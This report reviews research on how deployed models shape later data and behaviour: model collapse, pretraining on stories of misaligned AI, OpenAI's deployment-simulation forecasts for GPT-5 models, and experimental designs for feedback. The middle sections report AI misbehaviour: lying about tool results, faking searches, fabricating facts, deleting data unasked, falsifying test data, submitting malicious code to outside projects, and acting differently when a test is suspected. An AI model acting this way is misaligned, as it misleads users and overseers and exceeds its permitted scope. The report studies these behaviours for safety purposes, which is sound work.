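Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that replacing all the data in every generation is unrealistic, because training sets have generally grown from one model to the next. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, and in the other, they added the new stories to everything collected so far.

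When new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation. When data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell for every size of model. The larger quantity of data explained only part of the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a collection as large as the accumulated one but written entirely by the latest model.

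A simplified mathematical model shows why. Suppose each generation fits a straight line to data that the previous one generated, with fresh random noise in every batch. If each new batch replaces the last, its noise adds the same amount of squared error every time, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the batches accumulate, the one added in generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fitted line 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. If the dataset grows at the same rate but the previous generation produces all of it afresh, each generation adds 1/i as much squared error, and that sum has no limit.

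| Error as a multiple of the first model's | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace them with a growing synthetic dataset | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Add to the old data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The language experiment is less reassuring than this table makes it look. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment's "real" data contained no human writing, and its simple vocabulary left few rare phrases to lose. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces. Accumulating data slowed the decline in those models but did not stop it, and the pictures gradually lost details such as glasses.

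Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which keeping the original data limited the error. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews others that conclude real data must remain a substantial share of the total. If synthetic text accumulates without limit, that share shrinks towards zero. On this evidence, models are unlikely to degrade into nonsense if their developers keep the old data, but they could still lose rare facts and minority ways of speaking with little change in average error.

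### Does writing about misaligned AI produce misaligned AI?

Text can also influence a new model through what it describes. The web contains many accounts of misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' or users' intentions, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. A model trained on these accounts might learn that AI systems behave this way and then do the same. If people wrote about its behaviour, the next model would have more such accounts to learn from.

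In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how text about AI affects the models trained on it. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in what their training data contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in such situations for the other.

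The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
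|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large benefit, which carried over to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that stories of bad AI cause harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% might mean only that the model lost a slight preference for the aligned answer. The other situations showed no rise. Filtering had a bigger effect, but it also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI.

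Tice and colleagues also put all four models through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given documents about aligned AI. The model given documents about misaligned AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one. One possible reason is that bad behaviour is easier to train away when the earlier training data included clear examples of it. However, in some versions of the experiment that added documents about misaligned AI only late in training, they did cause a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour.

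These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run for each mix of data. Choosing between two written options is also easier than acting well over a long task. The post-training left out some now-common methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The study didn't test whether a deployed model's behaviour changes what people write about AI enough to affect the next model.

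### Testing successors

No test of a single model before release could show how its text will affect later models, because that depends on how much of the text spreads and what other developers do with it. The developer of a later model can test that model for misaligned choices or lost knowledge, but the test for lost knowledge needs text that people wrote. If the test text comes from the recent web, earlier models may have written part of it, and a new model that had lost the same rare phrases as those models could still score well. Text from before language models were widespread is also worth preserving because, according to Shumailov and colleagues, developers may find it increasingly difficult to train newer models without it or another large supply of human writing.

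In narrower settings, a developer can forecast how a model will change the next dataset. Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, simulated data collection that focuses on cases the current model finds difficult, which changes how common each category is. They trained a small add-on to predict the new proportions from a summary of the model, such as its accuracy on different groups. The add-on multiplies the model's score for each category by the predicted proportion divided by the old one, so if a category's proportion is predicted to double, its score doubles too. After a few rounds of retraining, this reduced the loss on new data and helped the researchers choose between candidate models before deploying them. The method works only if the developer knows which property of the model drives the change, which is much harder to identify for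 a chatbot whose text spreads across the web.

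## How well do forecasts made before release match a language model's later behaviour?

A developer that replaces one chatbot with another can show the new model people's conversations with the old one before release, count how often the new model misbehaves, and later check that count against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They work at OpenAI, and two of them, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, also worked on the experiment that trained a model on simulated users' approval.

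### Replaying old conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message, including the old model's earlier replies.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
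4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, labels the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The forecast is therefore based on how the new model responds to the old model's mix of inputs. If that mix stays the same after release and the simulation is realistic, the forecast and the later rate should differ only by chance.

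Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The models were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool returned. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

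The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team therefore made its main forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release.

### Direction and size of the changes

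OpenAI's usual tests include a set of "challenging prompts", real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on disallowed content. In the 13 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times.

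Only four of those 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the challenging prompts predicted two. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The simulation still looks better, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the overall scores.

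The simulation also gives a rate, which the challenging prompts don't give directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would be a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios.

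These figures need a baseline, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every release. The actual rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 correlate at about 0.88 with the forecasts and at about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both. Someone who had skipped the simulation and assumed that nothing would change would have scored almost as well on both measures.

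The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

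### No overall gain over assuming no change

The team's main registered test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the counts observed later. On average, the simulation did no better than a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The simulation was better at predicting lying about tools, but it was worse at predicting fabricated facts by almost exactly the same amount. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

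Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. Its estimate was closer to the later rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a decision about release, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed.

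Before release, a developer can see where the forecast differs from the old rate, but not which of them is closer to the rate after release. The two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the forecast was closer in four of them. On this evidence, a forecast of a large change in one category is a reason to investigate, but a weak basis for a decision.

The researchers also converted results from the challenging prompts into estimated rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier releases. The simulation was closer than these estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the calculation after seeing the outcomes. With the original forecasts of 6 March, the simulation's advantage over either alternative was not statistically significant.

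The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the behaviour to nearly disappear, but its rate more than tripled.

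The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did better with calculator hacking. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about the problem before launch. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour that they found in hindsight.

### Did the inputs change, or was the simulation unrealistic?

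A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues reran the simulation after release, using conversations users had with the new model.

GPT-5.2's rate of hateful content serves as an example. The published table doesn't label every simulated rate by its source, but its layout implies these three figures per 100,000 replies:

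- 27.6 for GPT-5.2 simulated on GPT-5.1's conversations, which was the forecast
- 14.3 for GPT-5.2 simulated on its own conversations
- 17.8 for GPT-5.2 in real use

The first two figures come from the same model and the same simulation, so they differ because of the conversations. Their ratio, 27.6/14.3, gives an input error of 1.93. The last two come from the same model and conversations from the same release, so their ratio, 17.8/14.3, gives an environment error of 1.24. The input error made the forecast too high and the environment error made it too low, so they partly cancel. The full error is 27.6/17.8, or about 1.55, which equals the input error divided by the environment error.

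For GPT-5.4, the worst errors arose because the simulation wasn't fully realistic. Williams and colleagues calculate that a perfectly realistic simulation would have reduced the largest error from 21 to about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated simulated replies and the software that ran ChatGPT. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't stop users from changing what they ask.

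The same split looks less reassuring for GPT-5.2:

| | Forecast, from GPT-5.1's conversations | Simulated on its own conversations | In use | Input error | Environment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

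Across all nine kinds of disallowed content in that comparison, the median input error was about 1.7 and the median environment error about 1.2. Some of these rates rest on few cases. For example, a rate of 6.2 per 100,000 means only about 12 flagged replies if each simulation covered 200,000. Separating input error from environment error also assumes that the researchers ran both simulations the same way.

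The simulation predicted the wrong direction for only one of the 13 large changes, the change in sexual content. Given the same conversations, GPT-5.2 produced less of it than GPT-5.1 (37.8 against 56.2 per 100,000), so the simulation predicted a fall. In actual use, the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. GPT-5.2 seems to have been less likely to produce sexual content in any given conversation, but it was used in more conversations that led to such content. Similarly, the rejection rate of the lender's frozen model rose because different people applied.

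### How much of the input shift did the release cause?

The input error measures the whole change in conversations between two releases. It equals the self-induced shift only if nothing else changed. In that case, GPT-5.2's feedback gap for disallowed sexual content would be 100.3 minus 37.8, or about 63 per 100,000 replies.

A release can change the inputs a model receives. Users who find that a model will help with something may ask for more of it, and users whose requests it refuses may give up or rephrase them. A model's earlier replies also form part of its input. If GPT-5.1 had already written something hateful, GPT-5.2 might continue writing hateful content in the simulation, although it would not have started on its own.

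The conversations used for GPT-5.1 came from November and early December, and those for GPT-5.2 from mid-December and January. Holidays, school terms and news could have changed what people asked. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

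Like the bank with its rising defaults, the researchers would need a comparison group, such as users who kept GPT-5.1 through the same weeks, to separate self-induced from external shift. Without one, external shift could hide some of the self-induced shift by pushing the rate in the opposite direction. The researchers now think they should have based their forecasts on only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a long period.

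### Conditions that made forecasting easier

Successive GPT-5 models were similar to one another, and the bound on the feedback gap shrinks as the new model gets closer to the old one, so these releases were a fairly easy case for forecasting. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a model with substantially new abilities or tools, which could attract requests that appear in no earlier conversation.

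The simulation also stops after one reply, before the user can react. It would miss a model that slowly draws someone into a delusion over fifty messages, unless the old conversations contained the steps leading up to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That may be because the graders counted flaws in single replies, and most of those flaws don't need a long build-up.

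The comparison for GPT-5.4 covered days 7 to 21 after release. That is too short a period to show slow adaptation, such as users growing dependent on a flattering model like the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Forecasts can also miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, but a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

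Researchers could partly overcome this by sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimated failure rate. Suppose every failure of one kind occurs in the 1% of conversations that mention weapons. If half the sample comes from those conversations, it will contain 50 times as many failures as an ordinary sample of the same size, so dividing its failure rate by 50 gives the ordinary rate. This works only if researchers know which conversations are risky and the old conversations include the kind of request that triggers the failure.

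The check for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic had a similar limit. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. Because a sample can by chance contain fewer cases than expected, they claimed to rule out only new behaviours that occur at least about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations, which would produce about 20 cases in the sample.

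### Forecasting the grader's verdict

The forecast and the later measurement both depend on the same graders, which were versions of GPT-5 Thinking, so agreement between the two doesn't test the graders. If a grader misses half of all lies in each case, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate. The researchers had validated the graders in earlier work.

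For misaligned actions, the graders also read the model's chain of thought. For example, they flag a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If a future model stopped writing down such doubts, the measured rate would fall in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast would still look accurate even though users were still getting false information.

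OpenAI also developed the models, ran the simulations and measured the results. Registering forecasts publicly makes it harder for the company to revise them once the results are in, and Williams and colleagues report corrections that weaken their own case. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better. But outsiders can't recount the flagged conversations because they are private.

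### Using public conversations

To see whether outsiders could make such forecasts, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

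Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of three of the real rate. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That is surprisingly good for conversations with much older models, and it suggests that how a model responds explains much of its rate of misbehaviour, even when the inputs are out of date. But it is too imprecise for close comparisons, because a factor of 2.44 is larger than most changes between releases.

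Outsiders would usually also lack the chain of thought. For misaligned actions, hiding it from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be due to chance. Outsiders would also need access to the model before release, and they could check their forecasts afterwards only if the developer published its real rates. The replication shows that public data can work for OpenAI's models, but the forecasts could be checked only because OpenAI ran the replication.

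### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent's work is harder to replay, because the files it used may have since been changed or deleted. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, such as deleting data.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They drew on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. This second model had access to the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time in which it could run commands, tool responses from other sessions, and read-only access to some network services.

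The researchers tested how realistic the simulations were by showing a judge model the real ending of a session next to a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 simulated its own sessions, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. This result is more useful, because a simulation could fool a judge and still give the wrong rate of a rare behaviour.

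OpenAI has used the method for later models, but checking the forecasts has been harder. In its GPT-5.6 safety report, OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own ChatGPT conversations, it again found a median environment error of 1.5.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work inside OpenAI. A seriously misaligned action is one that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored staff using the model. This supports the method, although some of the sessions in the simulation came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the inputs already included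 some of the new model's own output.

By contrast, the forecast for the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was a decrease in seriously misaligned actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for such actions and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the judge now picked the simulated ending only 42.6% of the time, so it could partly tell the simulation from real sessions.

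### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make a test misleading even if deployment changes nothing in the world. A test may contain cues that real requests lack, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. If the model behaves better when these cues are present, the test will underestimate its misbehaviour in ordinary use.

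Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure this in GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, and more broadly for reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the model, which they call metagaming.

| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
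|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Model mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

Ordinary tests were very easy to recognise, but simulated conversations looked much like real ones, which is a clear advantage of replaying messages from real users. Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out what it could do. A reply to a forum announcement, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests why the model mentioned tests even less often in the simulation than in real use. Tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test, and they may have been rarer in a simulation without realistic tools.

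A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. According to monitors that read the model's chain of thought, awareness of being tested affected its decisions more in alignment tests than in real or simulated use. This finding rests on interpreting what the model wrote, not on removing the awareness and measuring how behaviour changed.

The advantage may be shrinking with newer models and more complicated tasks. In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those came from a mixture of models, so we can't use it to estimate how often Astra would suspect a test in real work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written that it suspected a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion therefore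 can't explain the whole improvement, though suspicion that Astra never wrote down still could.

Outside testers had the same difficulty. According to the system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo didn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra often voiced awareness of the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

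Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise, for example by submitting malicious code to them. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, but the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only because it believed that nothing was real, the test overstated the danger. But models from other developers had made the same assumption in earlier security incidents, when parts of their environment were real.

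## How can a system be tested while it is changing its own data?

Test data collected while nobody acted on a system's forecasts cannot be used to measure feedback, meaning how much the forecasts change later data once people act on them. To measure it, a tester needs cases in which the forecast, or the action that followed it, varied for some reason unrelated to the case. Some institutions already have such cases in their records. The rest have to create them through experiments, which take more resources as they grow from single decisions to whole models and then to whole populations.

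### Records of past predictions

The cheapest design reuses the records of a model already in use. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study predictions that change outcomes but leave features alone, as when a property website's estimate influences the price at which a house sells. In their simplest model,

sale price = g(features) + α × estimate + noise

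where α is the strength of the feedback. Suppose an engineer fits a new model to past sales but has no record of the old estimates. With squared loss, switching from the old estimates to new ones adds this much to the model's loss:

α² × average squared difference between the old and new estimates

If α is 0.3 and the estimates typically differ by £20,000, the switch adds a typical error of £6,000, however many past sales the engineer has.

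Recording the old estimates and using them as an input can solve this. The method works if those estimates were partly random, took only a few values, or varied in a more complicated way than the true relationship. The third condition holds, for example, if house values rise smoothly with floor area but the old model had so many parameters that its estimates wobble up and down. If sale prices wobble in the same places, the estimates probably moved them, because floor area alone would have given a smooth curve.

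That inference is weaker than one from random variation. If prices jump at some floor area for another reason, such as a tax rule, the engineer could mistake the jump for an effect of the estimate. The method also assumes that one house's estimate doesn't affect the price of another. An institution that never stored its predictions can't use the method, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues want data collectors to start storing them.

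### Simulated responses

A simulation puts nobody at risk and can include responses that haven't happened yet. The usual test of a trading model replays old prices, which don't react to the model's orders. Schmitt suggests adding a price response to each order, then adding rival traders who learn from those orders, and then running many similar models at once to see whether models that are safe alone fail together. Market simulators such as ABIDES, in which software traders trade with one another, already allow this.

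It is hard to know whether the simulated responses are realistic. Matching past data is a weak check. If the trader has never traded, a simulator in which each unit bought raises the price by 0.1 will match the old prices as well as one in which it raises the price by 0.5. A better check is to build the simulator without the data from one past release and test whether it can forecast those data.

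The add-on that Demirel and colleagues trained on a few earlier deployments comes close to this, and it still worked when the next model was built on a different neural network. But their simulated data responded to every model by the same rule, whereas real people may invent a tactic that none of the earlier deployments provoked.

A developer can use even an unchecked simulator to reject a model without an experiment, if the model does badly at every plausible strength of feedback. If it does badly at only some of them, someone has to measure the actual strength.

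### Randomising the action

The most direct measurement varies what the institution does after a prediction. Suppose a trader's model recommends buying on 10,000 occasions. Each time, the trader tosses a coin and either buys one unit or does nothing, so there are about 5,000 cases of each. If the noise in each price change has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

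√(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02

Suppose the price rises by 0.30 more when the trader buys. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a unit, β, then runs from about 0.26 to 0.34, which rules out both simulators above. With noise of this size, the perfect forecaster in Schmitt's linear model has a loss of 1 + β² after deployment. The trader can therefore expect a loss between 1.07 and 1.12, compared with 1.00 on old records.

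The trader need not hold back half the time, which matters when holding back does harm. If the trader holds back on only one occasion in ten, the standard error rises to 0.033, and at one in a hundred it rises to 0.10.

The experiment estimates the average effect of acting, for actions of the size tried and over the period studied. The estimate is reliable only if acting on one case doesn't affect the others. This condition fails for navigation apps, because redirecting half the cars also reduces traffic for the other half. Like an experiment that randomises predictions, this one can't measure the effect of applicants altering their features, because the randomisation happens after they have applied.

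### Comparing two models that share data

To measure a model's full effect, an institution can run an ordinary A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions of the model. The result is wrong when both versions keep learning from a shared pool of data during the test, because the data each collects then helps or harms the other's performance. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call this error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

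An invented example based on their model shows how the error can reverse a result. Recommender A tries out unfamiliar items, while B sticks to items that it knows are popular. Before any learning from the data they produce, A gets 10 clicks per user and B gets 12. Learning from A's data adds 6 clicks per user if everyone uses A, while learning from B's data adds 2 if everyone uses B. Assume that data help both recommenders equally and that half the data give half the benefit.

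| Design | Clicks with A | Clicks with B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same recommender | 16 | 14 | +2 |
| Half use each, shared data | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| Half use each, separate data | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Whole clusters use each, shared data | 15.5 | 14.5 | +1 |

If recommenders A and B are tested while learning from the same data, B benefits from A's exploration without taking on the losses that exploring causes, so B wins even though A is better. Giving each recommender only its own data prevents this, but each then has half as much to learn from, which hurts A more than B.

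The last row shows the result of randomising clusters of similar users instead of individuals, assuming that three-quarters of the data relevant to a user come from that user's own cluster. The rest come from other clusters and cause the remaining error.

Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, sharing data made people appear to take up a recommender's suggestions almost ten times as often as they would have if everyone had used it. Separating the data and randomising by cluster both reduced this bias. A third design, which also divided the items so that each group saw only half, reduced it most in the main comparison. Clustering reduced it least and gave less precise estimates, but it didn't add a new bias by limiting the data or items available to each recommender.

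Brennan and colleagues found signs of the same bias on a large commercial platform. In a test that assigned whole countries to either a new recommender or the old one, the new recommender promoted recently published content. Viewing also shifted toward recent content in countries that kept the old recommender, especially those whose viewing overlapped most with that of countries using the new one. They caution that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous, since countries with similar tastes may have changed together for other reasons.

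Shared data can also mislead a model that has less information than the one it is tested against. Suppose one recommender advertises umbrellas only when it rains, and the other has no weather data. The second learns from the pooled records that umbrella adverts get many clicks, so it shows them in sunshine too. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an error of this kind that lasts as long as the test does, and finds that keeping separate records removes the error but reduces the sample size.

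### When the wrong model wins

A company may not care about the exact size of the bias if it still picks the right model. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when a company comparing bandit algorithms will pick the right one despite the bias. These algorithms repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards, so they must balance trying new options against repeating the best one so far.

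A greedy algorithm, which always repeats the option that has done best so far, can get stuck on a poor one. When it runs alone, its expected losses, relative to always choosing the best option, grow in proportion to time. When it shares data in a test with an algorithm that explores, those losses stop growing, because the other algorithm's data show which option is best. The greedy algorithm then looks better in the test than the algorithm whose data it relies on. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, sharing data doesn't change how the two rank.

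Li and colleagues propose a check that fits how companies already work. The company moves more users to the apparent winner and watches the average over all users. If that average falls, the test has probably picked the wrong model. In the invented example, moving from 50% to 90% of users on B lowers the overall average from 15 clicks to 14.2. B leads A by 2 clicks throughout, so comparing only the two groups would not reveal the drop.

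A company can also keep the shared data but drop the records most likely to be misleading. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this method at Dable, an advertising company whose models choose an advert and bid for the space to show it. When Dable tests a new model against its current one, a record from the current model enters the new model's training data only if the new model would have ranked the same advert highly and bid nearly as much. Suppose the current model bid $1.00 to show an advert, and the new model ranks that advert fourth of 30 and would have bid 80 cents. A filter that accepts adverts in the top fifth but allows only a 10% shortfall in the bid would drop the record, because the new model might have lost the auction with its lower bid.

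In live bidding, models with such filters stayed closer to a reference model free of interference than models that shared everything or nothing did, on measures such as click rates and cost per click. The best settings varied, so each company would have to find its own.

Another option is to switch all users back and forth between the models. This avoids having two groups at once, but one model's effects carry over into the other's period. Someone may see a product under one recommender on Monday and buy it under the other on Tuesday. Demand also changes with the weather and the economy, so the company needs many switches to average out these changes.

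### Staged rollouts

Some feedback appears only when many people use a system. A staged rollout raises the share of users, capital or decisions that a model controls, and measures the loss at each stage. Schmitt calls the resulting graph a crowding curve. For the bold forecaster in his market example, the formula gives these losses:

| Adoption | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0% (old records) | 0.250 |
| 5% | 0.255 |
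| 10% | 0.268 |
| 20% | 0.323 |
| 40% | 0.542 |
| 80% | 1.416 |

A pilot at 5% adoption would give almost the same results as the historical test. A straight line through the results at 5% and 10% would forecast a loss of 0.46 at 80% adoption, about a third of the true figure. The extra loss here grows with the square of adoption, so it quadruples whenever adoption doubles. A firm that doesn't know how its loss changes with adoption should expand in smaller steps as losses begin to rise.

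Each stage also has to last long enough for most of its effect to appear. In Brown and colleagues' model of slow reactions, if a quarter of the remaining effect arrives each month, 25% of the full effect has appeared after one month, 68% after four months, and 90% after eight. A firm that raises adoption every month would always measure reactions to a mixture of earlier stages.

The outside world changes during a rollout, so if losses rise as adoption goes from 10% to 40%, a recession could be the cause. To account for this, the firm can introduce the model in different regions at different times, in random order, and leave some regions without it until the end. Comparing the regions is sound only if they are fairly separate. Share prices are the same everywhere, so no region could serve as a comparison group for a trading model.

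### Loosening a threshold step by step

A staged rollout may reveal harm only after causing it. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for keeping the loss below a chosen limit throughout. The procedure adjusts one number, such as the highest forecast risk at which a lender approves an application automatically, without changing the model.

The lender starts at the safe extreme, where it approves nobody automatically and people review every application. Before each increase, it calculates

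loss the new cut-off would have on current data + margin for sampling error + τ × size of the increase

and chooses the highest cut-off that keeps this sum within the limit. The last term guards against feedback. It works if τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, meaning the most that the loss can move, through changes in applicants, for each unit of change in the cut-off.

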